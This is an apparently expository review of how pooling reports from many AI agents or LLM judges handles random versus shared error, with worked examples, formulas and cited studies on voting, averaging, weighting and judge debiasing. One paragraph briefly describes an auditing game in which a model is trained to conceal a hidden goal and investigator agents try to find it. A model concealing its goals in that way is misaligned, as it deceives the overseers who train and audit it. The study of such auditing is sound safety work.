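# Correcting shared bias when pooling reports from many AI agents

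## Pooled reports, random error and shared error

Pooling means asking several AI agents the same question and combining their answers into one. The agents may be copies of a single language model or models from different developers. Each agent's answer to a question is called a report, and it can be a verdict, a score, a probability or a number. The question, case or text that the agents report on is called an item. Developers pool reports because a single report from a language model is unreliable. The same model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

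The justification for pooling votes goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, from eighteenth-century France. If voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, treats repeated sampling and panels of AI judges as present-day cases of the theorem. For numerical estimates, the error of an average of N estimates falls in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred estimates err a tenth as much as one, provided their errors are independent and average out to zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that this rule follows arithmetically from those premises, and that the open question is whether they hold. There is reason to doubt that they hold for language models,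 because developers train them on much the same text by similar methods. The models may well make the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove a shared mistake.

### Four ways of pooling

Repeated sampling is the simplest pooling method. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so several runs on one question follow different lines of reasoning, and the most common final answer is used. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as self-consistency, and it is still a standard baseline. For example, *ParaTempo* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to run reasoning in parallel, compares its method with a majority vote over 16 runs per question. Voting needs answers that fall into clear classes, such as names or numbers. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that gather and use knowledge, also describes votes weighted by a score for each run. For longer answers, it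 describes an aggregator model that reads every run and writes a single response.

Language models now grade the output of other language models, either by scoring one text at a time or by choosing the better of two. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two formats can disagree, since a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4 but still prefer the second in a direct comparison. A judge panel pools several models' assessments of the same text by vote or average. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024 and reported that groups of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accepts that result but finds that the best single judge can outperform its own panel, because highly correlated judges mostly repeat one another.

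Forecasting systems average probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which ten agents search the news independently and each estimates the probability of an event. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. On 498 benchmark questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the plain mean of ten scored 0.1140. A language model that read the ten forecasts and produced its own scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, which Alur and colleagues attribute to the model giving outlying opinions too much weight. A supervising agent that could search for new evidence on the points where the ten disagreed scored 0.1125, better than the mean. Part of that gain came from the new evidence rather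 than from a better way of combining the forecasts.

Some systems pool whole investigations. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, subagents explore different aspects of a question in parallel and summarize their findings for a lead agent. Anthropic tested a similar arrangement in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), on a game in which an agent must uncover a hidden goal that a model has been trained to conceal. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts. When an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel investigators, the success rate rose to 42%. Single investigators tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, presumably not always the same one, so pooling could recover much of what any one of them missed, but not a clue that they all overlooked.

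### Random error and shared error

Fixation on a hypothesis that varies from run to run is a different kind of error from a clue that nobody notices. Fortuna and Bertalanič separate the two by splitting the error of each answer into parts, and the split works for reports of any kind that one can put on a scale:

error of a report = overall bias + item-level error + random error

Overall bias is the average error over all items, such as a judge's general leniency. Item-level error is any further error shared by all repeated reports on one item. Random error is the remainder, which differs between repeated reports on the same item. Suppose a model that grades essays awards half a point too much on average. It gives one essay a further two points too many because it misses a false claim, and its grade for that essay still varies, from a 7 on one run to an 8 on the next. A hundred repeated gradings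 would average out the variation between runs, but the essay's average grade would still be two and a half points too high.

Means, medians and trimmed means (which drop the most extreme values before averaging) all keep any error that the reports share, because adding 10 to every report raises the pooled result by 10. Voting can make a shared error worse. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 60% of its runs, that answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of runs grows.

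Shared error is overall bias or item-level error that several reporters have in common. Copies of one model given the same prompt have the same overall bias and the same item-level errors. Different models may share only some of these errors, and if one model is too lenient and another too strict, averaging their reports cancels part of the bias.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, make another distinction, between judgment bias and judgment error. A judge is biased, in their sense, when something irrelevant to the task, such as length or a confident tone, affects its verdict. It makes a judgment error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which answer is right, for instance when it accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a researcher can test for bias by adding an irrelevant feature to a text and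 seeing whether the verdict changes, but cannot test for missing knowledge or reasoning this way. Pooling reports does not remove either fault if the reporters share it.

### A worked example

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50. All agents share a bias of +10, so their reports centre on 60, and each report has its own random error with a standard deviation of 20. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of a single report is √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4. Averaging N reports divides the random error's standard deviation by √N but doesn't change the bias, so the root-mean-square error becomes √(10² + 20²/N).

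| Reports averaged | Typical error | Typical error after subtracting 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The first hundred reports cut the error by more than half, and the next 9,900 reduce it by only another 0.2. Pooling also makes the wrong answer look precise. An analyst who computed a 95% interval from the scatter of 100 reports would get about 60 plus or minus 4, which excludes the truth. With 10,000 reports, the interval would narrow to plus or minus 0.4. The shared error of +10 doesn't affect the scatter, which depends only on random error, so the interval doesn't account for it.

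Close agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and disagreement is weak evidence that pooling has failed. Fujie shows that when independent advisers vote and each is right less than 80% of the time, with enough advisers some visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority, even though the majority keeps getting more reliable.

The right-hand column of the table shows the typical error after a correction. If the bias is estimated at +8, for example from past cases with known answers, subtracting that estimate leaves a bias of 2. The typical error of the 100-report mean then drops from 10.2 to 2.8. The same subtraction barely helps a single report, where random error dominates, so a correction helps most when many reports have already been pooled. The estimate does not have to be exact, since subtracting anything between 0 and 20 brings the centre of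 the reports closer to 50. A correction does harm only if it has the wrong sign or exceeds twice the true bias.

### What it means to know a bias

People often know the direction of a bias but have no estimate of its size, such as +8. Zhou and colleagues establish the direction for judges by starting with pairs of answers in which human annotators preferred one. For most of the biases they study, they then add an irrelevant but appealing feature, such as an authoritative-sounding citation, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, 1,087 verdicts across all the biases changed from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. These counts show the direction of the bias, but not how many points to subtract in ordinary use, where such features appear at their natural rate and sometimes do accompany better answers. In the worked example, an analyst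 who knew only the direction would know to go below 60 but not how far.

Measuring the average size of a judge's bias requires separating it from differences in the quality of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges from four families of open-weight models favour answers from their own family. The obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge look unbiased. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, and the measure mostly reflected that difference. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges both showed a bias of 7.6 points. A correction based on the first measure would have penalised Qwen's answers partly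 for their quality.

Correcting a bias also requires knowing which items it affects. If agents are 10 too high on half the items and 10 too low on the other half, their average bias is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the pooled answer is still off by 10 on every item. Correcting these errors requires something in the item or in the reports on it that indicates which half the item belongs to.

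Several biases of language models are familiar enough that one can at least state their direction:

- Judges tend to prefer longer, more elaborate answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by padding answers with harmless filler; their measure of the effect was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones.
- Judges respond to the position of an answer. Swapping the order of two answers changed 14.7% of verdicts from one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, and reversed 55.4% of the pairs in the panel of Awuni and colleagues.
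- Some judges favour their own output, according to several earlier studies. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points for answers from the judge's family, although no judge saw text that it had written itself.
- Forecasting models hedge toward 0.5. Alur and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.85 for which a model answers 0.6.
- Models pull numbers toward the middle. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on rough estimation problems overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossing point typically around two million.

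The errors from hedging and the pull toward the middle change sign from item to item, so their average over many items can be close to zero while individual reports are badly off. But these errors follow a pattern that a rule can correct for. For probabilities, the usual scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8, or odds of four to one, has log-odds of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Hedging shrinks forecasts toward zero on this scale, and multiplying by a number greater than one stretches them back out. This helps only if the forecasts were already on the right side of 0.5.

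### Kinds of evidence

Whether a shared error can be found and removed depends on what is known beyond the reports themselves. Under stated assumptions about how the reporters err, theory can establish what would remain undetermined even with unlimited reports, but it can't establish whether real models meet those assumptions. That requires measurements on questions with known answers. The results hold only for the models and questions tested, and developers replace models every few months.

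Human forecasters, opinion polls and climate models have much longer records than AI agents, which can show whether a correction kept working when conditions changed. Their errors have different causes from a language model's, so the lessons carry over by analogy. Controlled experiments on AI systems provide more direct evidence. Researchers apply a recalibration, a new voting rule, a checked sample of known answers or a more varied pool, and compare accuracy with and without it, though usually on items much like those used to develop the correction. Working systems show which of these methods people adopt and what they cost to run. However, true answers are scarcest in these systems, and without them it is hard to distinguish a pool whose bias has been removed from one whose reports merely agree.

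## Theory: what averaging and voting can remove

To derive the limits of pooling, it helps to give each part of an error a symbol. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the error of report k on item j as

eⱼₖ = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

where μ is the overall bias, cⱼ is the item-level error and uⱼₖ is the random error of that one report. The item-level errors average to zero over all items, because any average left over would count as part of μ. The random errors average to zero over repeated reports on the same item. The scale can be points for grades, log-odds for probabilities, or logarithms for quantities that range from dozens to billions.

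### What an average leaves behind

If every input shifts by the same amount, the mean, median and trimmed mean shift by that amount too. The pooled answer's error on item j is therefore μ + cⱼ plus the result of applying the same pooling rule to the random errors.

For the mean, the last part is easy to calculate. If the random errors are independent, their average has a variance N times smaller than that of a single one. Squaring the pooled error and averaging over items makes the cross terms vanish, since cⱼ and the random errors both average to zero, and leaves

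mean squared error of N averaged reports = μ² + A + B/N

Here A is the variance of the item-level errors across items, and B is the variance of the random error on an item, averaged over items. Only the B/N term depends on the number of reports, N.

Suppose agents have a bias of +10 and random errors with a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier worked example, plus item-level errors with a standard deviation of 15. The root-mean-square error of one report is √(100 + 225 + 400) ≈ 26.9. Averaging 100 reports reduces it to 18.1, and averaging more cannot bring it below √325 ≈ 18.0. An analyst who knew the bias exactly and subtracted it from the 100-report mean would still have an error of 15.1, nearly all of it item-level error.

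Fortuna and Bertalanič call μ² + A a floor for every rule that shifts with its inputs. The floor is exact for the mean. A median's error can be slightly above or below it if the random errors are lopsided, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean and may be closer to the truth. The rule "take the mean and subtract 8" also shifts with its inputs and can easily have an error below the floor, but the 8 has to come from a source other than the pooled reports.

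### Correlation on one item and over many

The errors of two agents can be independent on every single item and still be strongly correlated over a set of items. Take two runs of the same model. On a given item they differ only by random error, so if one run comes out higher than usual, the other is no more likely to do so. The correlation on a fixed item is zero. Over many items, however, both runs contain cⱼ, and where one is far too high the other usually is too. The covariance of their errors over items is A and the variance of each is A + B, so their correlation is

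r = A / (A + B)

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's rough estimation problems, the correlation on a fixed item ranged from −0.010 to +0.032 across models, while the correlation over items was typically 0.906. A developer who measured only the fixed-item correlation would conclude that the runs were independent and wrongly expect averaging to work well.

The fixed-item correlation can also rise above zero when some agents share something that others do not. In the same study, the prompt varied between some teams. For one model, teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 when measured against the average of all teams, because teammates shared the effect of their team's prompt.

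Neither correlation measures the overall bias. A correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their averages, so adding a constant to every error doesn't change it. If two agents are each 10 points too high on average and otherwise err independently, their error correlation is zero.

### The effective number of reports

A correlation over items translates into an effective number of reports: the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Leave the overall bias aside and let σ² = A + B be the error variance of a single report. Since A = rσ² and B = (1 − r)σ², the error variance of an average, A + B/N, becomes

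(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

An average of n independent reports of the same quality would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of reports = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent reports approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2. At 0.1, a thousand reports are worth about 10. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.906 for a single model, which makes thirty reports worth 1.1 independent ones.

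The result is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain how to calculate the equivalent number: work out how uncertain a decision maker remains after hearing a group of equally correlated experts, then find how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the gain from one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

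In practice, some pairs of reporters are more alike than others, but a formula with a single r still holds on average. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the mean squared error of a group forecast, averaged over every possible group of k forecasters from a larger pool, is exactly (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]. Here σ² is the average error variance, and r is the average covariance divided by that variance. A particular group can do better or worse than this average.

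Diebold and colleagues applied this formula to a long-running survey of professional forecasters in the United States. For the shortest forecast horizon, r was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts left 84% of a single forecaster's mean squared error, and averaging fifteen left 82%. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 61%. The formula also shows that adding one forecaster to a group of k reduces mean squared error by σ²(1 − r)/(k(k + 1)). Going from one forecaster to two therefore helps 55 times as much as going from ten to eleven, whatever the correlation.

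Broomell and Budescu recount that Hogarth had derived a formula of the same form in 1978, but his used the correlation between the experts' opinions, while Clemen and Winkler's uses the correlation between their errors. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so their opinions would have a correlation of 1, even though neither made any errors. Hogarth's formula shows that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding one with a better individual record.

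The effective number describes only the variance of the pooled error, so it too leaves out the overall bias.

### Majority votes

Majority voting can make a group almost certain to be right, or almost certain to be wrong, even when each vote is only weak evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of independent voters, each right with probability p. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below it. If p is exactly one half, the votes carry no information.

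With p = 0.8, a majority of three errs 10.4% of the time, a majority of five 5.8%, and a majority of eleven 1.2%. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) shows that for any p above one half, a majority of N voters errs with probability at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²). The error falls slowly when voters are barely better than chance. At p = 0.55, about 1,400 votes are needed to bring the bound down to one in a thousand.

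When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is the most common, even without a majority. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its runs and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers, the right answer will win with enough runs.

The theorem assumes that every question is equally hard, but a model may be right in nearly all its runs on one question and in few of them on the next. Let S be everything the voters have in common on an item (the question itself, the prompt, similar training), and let p(S) be the probability that a voter is right given S. Once S is fixed, the votes are independent, so the theorem applies to each item separately. With very many voters, the majority is right where p(S) is above one half and wrong where it is below. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate therefore approaches the probability that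 p(S) is below one half. Aksu proves this for the case where p(S) is never exactly one half.

The following cases all have an average accuracy of 80%, but voting has very different effects on them.

| Accuracy of each voter | Error of one vote | Error of an infinite majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every item | 20% | 0% |
| 0.9 on half the items, 0.7 on the rest | 20% | 0% |
| 1 on four fifths of items, 0 on the rest | 20% | 20% |
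| 1 on two thirds of items, 0.4 on the rest | 20% | 33% |

In the second case, the voters err more often on the harder half of the items, so their errors are correlated. The majority still converges on the correct answer for every item, but the correlation slows it down. In the last case, voting does worse than asking one agent, because accuracy on a third of the items falls from 40% to zero.

### How large the remaining error is

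To estimate how often a common factor pushes voters below one half, one needs a model of how it varies. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use one built from normal distributions. Each agent i has a hidden score on each item,

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

W is the same for all agents on the item, εᵢ is specific to agent i, and both are standard normal variables. An agent is right when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so each agent is right with probability p overall. The parameter ρ, called the latent correlation, is the correlation between the agents' hidden scores.

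In an infinite group, half the agents have an εᵢ above zero and half have one below. The agent in the middle has a score of √ρ · W, and the majority is wrong exactly when this score exceeds the cutoff. That gives

error of an infinite majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

If agents have an accuracy of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.5, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842. Dividing by √0.5 = 0.707 gives 1.19, which a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability of 11.7%. Voting among an unlimited number of these agents therefore reduces the error from 20% to 11.7%, while voting among just three independent agents would reduce it to 10.4%. With the same correlation but an accuracy of 0.95, the error would fall from 5% to 1%, so voting reduces error by a larger proportion when agents are more accurate.

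Li and Hai estimated latent correlations from 174,384 votes in which 28 language models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. The median correlation between repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, so voting among them would change nothing. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. Under the formula, a vote among agents with accuracy 0.8 and that correlation would be wrong at least 13.9% of the time, however many agents voted.

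The latent correlation is larger than the correlation between the votes. At an accuracy of 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29 between whether one agent is right and whether another is. Some papers use the same symbol for both, but putting the vote correlation into the Gaussian formula gives a floor that is too low.

Even the right correlation does not determine how much error remains after voting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which all the votes on an item are identical with probability r and independent otherwise. The majority in a large pool is then wrong only when the votes are identical and wrong, which happens with probability r(1 − p). With an accuracy of p = 0.8 and a vote correlation of r = 0.5, that is 10%. The last case in the table has the same accuracy and vote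 correlation, but its remaining error is 33%. The Gaussian model cannot reproduce that case, because for agents better than chance it never gives a majority a higher error than a single agent. Measured correlations between pairs of agents can indicate that voting may fail, but predicting the failure rate requires data on how often most of the pool is wrong together.

The size of the floor also affects how best to use a fixed amount of computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares many parallel samples with one agent that thinks for longer. In its model, given enough computation, the parallel samples do better if their shared failures are rarer than the errors the single agent would make however long it thought.

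Shared errors also weaken stricter voting rules. Suppose a system releases an output only if five agents all approve it, and each agent approves 25% of bad outputs. Five independent agents would all approve a bad output about 0.1% of the time. At a latent correlation of 0.5, they would do so about 4% of the time. Li and Hai add that the correlation may differ between good and bad outputs. If agents tend to be fooled together by bad outputs but object to good ones for unrelated reasons, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than one might expect.

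All these limits apply to rules that use only the agents' answers. In the Gaussian model, Li and Hai prove that no rule based on the votes alone can eliminate the error when the correlations are positive, even with infinitely many voters. A rule that also uses the agents' reasoning has more information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lines up several agents' reasoning, finds the steps where they diverge and has a model judge which branch is better supported. It was tested on items where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, so a majority vote would score zero. The system recovered the right answer on 65% of such items in one set of mathematics problems and 82% in another. Rules that choose among the agents' answers still fail when every agent is wrong, so the all-wrong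 rate still limits them.

### Why more spread need not help

Advocates of diverse pools sometimes appeal to an identity that relates the error of an average to the disagreement among the reports. Let y be the true value, x̄ the mean of N reports and xₖ one of the reports. Its error splits into two parts:

xₖ − y = (xₖ − x̄) + (x̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the reports. The cross term disappears, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

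squared error of the mean = average squared error of the reports − spread of the reports

where the spread is the average squared deviation from x̄. This holds for any set of numbers, with no assumptions about independence or bias. It follows that the mean always has a squared error at least as small as the average report's. It seems to follow too that more spread makes the mean more accurate, but that would be true only if the average squared error stayed the same.

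Three pairs of reports on a quantity whose true value is 50 show the difference:

| Reports | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 and 62 | 104 | 4 | 100 |
| 50 and 70 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 42 and 62 | 104 | 100 | 4 |

The second pair has a larger spread than the first, 100 instead of 4, and its average squared error is larger by the same amount, but its mean is still 60. The third pair has the same spread as the second but a much more accurate mean. Its reports are off by 8 and 12, like the first pair's, but they lie on opposite sides of the truth.

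Raising every agent's random error has the same effect as moving from the first pair to the second. For repeated runs of one model, the spread consists of random error. Extra random error adds almost equally to the average squared error and to the spread, so subtracting the spread from the average squared error again leaves μ² + A + B/N, and the mean is slightly less accurate than before.

The effective number of reports can be misleading. In the example with A = 225 and B = 400, the correlation r is 0.36 and the effective number can't exceed 2.8. Doubling B lowers r to 0.22 and raises the limit to 4.6, although no agent has improved and the floor on the error is the same. The limit rises because the effective number compares the pool with a single report, and a single report is now less accurate. So Fortuna and Bertalanič credit a change with reducing item-level error only if A falls and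 the team's answers improve. The same test would be useful for evaluating any more varied pool.

### Weighting the reports

A plain mean weights every report equally. Unequal weights can do better if some reporters are more accurate than others, or if some pairs of reporters are more alike. Bates and Granger (1969) introduced the idea with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They used each set's past errors to choose the weights and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

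Suppose the two forecasters' errors average to zero, have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises it:

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20. If the errors are uncorrelated, the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 8.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the better forecaster gets all the weight, and the other adds nothing. At 0.8, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.33 and the other gets −0.33, and the standard deviation is again 8.9.

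The second forecaster's weight is negative because, at such a high correlation, the two forecasters usually err in the same direction and the second errs by more. When the second forecast is above the first, both are probably too high, so the best estimate lies below them. Weights can therefore remove some shared item-level error if the reporters have it in different amounts and the differences can be estimated from past errors. Runs of one model with one prompt have equal variances and equal correlations, so the formula gives them equal weights, which cannot remove their shared error.

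For a larger group, the best weights depend on each reporter's error variance and the correlation between each pair's errors. Ten reporters have 45 pairs, and errors in estimating so many quantities can cancel the benefit of weighting. Diebold and colleagues note that simple averages have long performed surprisingly well against combinations that are better in theory.

None of this removes a bias that all the reporters share. The derivation assumes that errors average to zero, as does the many-forecaster version that Clemen and Winkler (1986) tested on forecasts of national output. If every reporter is 10 too high on average, any combination whose weights add up to one will also be 10 too high on average. Different biases can cancel, as biases of +10 and −5 do with weights of one third and two thirds.

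*Improved methods of combining forecasts* compares several ways of combining forecasts of quarterly hog prices and finds that the best is to add a constant and not require the weights to sum to one. The constant can correct the average error that all the forecasts share. Fitting it requires past forecasts with known outcomes, and the constant does not correct errors that average to zero across items.

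## Theory: why reports alone may not reveal a shared bias

The reports in the earlier worked example centred on 60 because the truth was 50 and the shared bias was +10. A truth of 60 with no bias would have produced reports with the same centre and scatter, so an analyst cannot distinguish the two cases using the reports alone, however many there are. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the given kind would determine it. Here, only the sum of the truth and the bias is identified.

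Adding items does not reveal a shared bias, because the reports would be the same if every item's true value were 5 higher and the bias 5 lower. The differences between items' true values can still be recovered from the reports, because a constant bias cancels out. A judge that is equally lenient to every answer can therefore rank the answers correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the bias depends on a feature that some answers have and others lack.

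Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose several models label comments as toxic or harmless, and an analyst wants to know what share is really toxic. The models might all be reacting to something unrelated to toxicity, and then any share from 0 to 100% would fit their verdicts equally well, including the pattern of which models agree. The verdicts cannot rule this out if the analyst puts no limits on how the models' errors depend on one another. Assuming that toxic comments attract at least as many "toxic" verdicts as harmless ones doesn't help, because both kinds could still attract equally many. A valid 95% confidence interval for the share would have to run from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

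### Separating quality from elaboration

A natural remedy for judges' preference for elaborate answers is to estimate it along with the quality of the answers and then remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone cannot supply the estimate. Their model gives the log-odds that a judge prefers answer i, in first place, to answer j, in second:

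log-odds = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Suppose a terse answer has quality 2, an elaborate one has quality 1.5, and position has no effect. If c, the judge's preference for elaboration, is 1, the log-odds in favour of the elaborate answer are 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the judge picks it 62% of the time although it is worse. If the elaborate answer instead has quality 2.5 and c is 0, the log-odds are also 0.5, but the judge is usually right because the elaborate answer is better.

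The same substitution works for a whole pool of answers. If we add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c, the log-odds of each comparison change by δxᵢ − δxⱼ − δ(xᵢ − xⱼ), which is zero. Since this holds for every pair, neither a better choice of pairs nor more repetitions can determine c. The comparisons identify only κ and, up to a constant, the apparent quality θ + cx. Xu and colleagues note that the algebra is familiar from the theory of psychological testing, but they object that people who correct language-model judges report c as if they had measured it.

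Software will still return a value for c if the model includes a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which values are plausible before any data come in. Xu and colleagues use priors that favour values of θ and c near zero. Many combinations fit the comparisons equally well, and the fitted model is the one among them that the priors make most probable. It has

c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

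where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² are the strengths of the priors on quality and on c. In their main experiments, N is 30, about half the answers are elaborate, λ is 1 and 1/τ² is 0.1. The formula then sets c to about 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers.

The correction treats nearly all of that difference as bias. This is right if elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average. If the elaborate ones are better by 0.5 and the judge's bias adds another 1, the correction subtracts about 1.5 and penalises them for being better. A stronger prior on c would make the correction subtract less, but no additional evidence would support the smaller amount.

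### How the correction performed

Xu and colleagues checked the proof on verdicts from four open-weight judges. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted everything else each time, and compared the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each fitted model accounts for the verdicts. A drop of about 2 would normally be enough to reject a value. The difference was 0.0000 in all 48 pools of answers, even as the number of comparisons per pool rose 26-fold to 6,320. Because the algebra guarantees this result, it is a check on the proof and not evidence about the judges.

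They then measured how the correction changes a ranking. Each pool had 30 short overviews of the Moon. Five were entirely correct, and the rest contained some false statements. About half of the 30 also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Recall is the share of the five correct overviews that appeared in the judge's top five.

| Judge | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
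|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first five judges gained between 0.20 and 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are individually statistically significant, because the other three judges had only three to five pools each. The frontier judges already found all five correct overviews, so they could not improve.

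The experiment also guaranteed that the prior's assumption held, because Xu and colleagues added the clauses without regard to quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the same correction reduced recall from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may also be biased toward longer answers.

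In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and it became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. The stronger the judge's bias, the higher the correlation at which the correction still helped. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79. An analyst who has only the judge's verdicts cannot measure this correlation for a new task, because it depends on the true quality of the answers.

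### Swapping the order and rewriting the answer

Position bias is easier to measure because an evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing their text. Suppose one answer leads the other by d in apparent quality, and being first adds κ to the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer. The log-odds for the first answer are then d + κ in one order and −d + κ in the other. If these are 1.5 and 0.5, half their sum gives κ = 1 and half their difference gives d = 0.5. This works even if every judge in a panel has the same position bias. It assumes only that κ is the same in both orders. If being first helps one answer more than the other, the difference biases the estimate of d.

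Among the 15 judges Xu and colleagues tested, κ ranged from −2.4 for DeepSeek-chat, which favoured the second answer, to +1.7 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which favoured the first. The share of verdicts that change when the order changes is a cruder measure. That share was 32% for the smallest judge Yang and colleagues tested, but some of those verdicts might have changed on a second reading in the same order.

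Swapping the order cannot reveal a preference for elaboration, because an elaborate answer is just as elaborate in second place, so the preference remains part of d. Results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better, show how much bias can remain. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) scored both orders to cancel position bias and found that 50 judges still agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

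To measure the preference for elaboration, Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in two forms, one terse and one with the empty clauses, and gave both forms the same θ. Quality therefore cancels out when a judge compares the two forms of one answer. The log-odds that the judge prefers the form placed first are c + κ if that form is elaborate and −c + κ if it is terse, so the two orders together determine c. With 40 answers in two forms each, the log-likelihood of the same verdicts now varied by 172.7 over the range of c where it had been flat. The only addition was the knowledge that the two forms were equally good.

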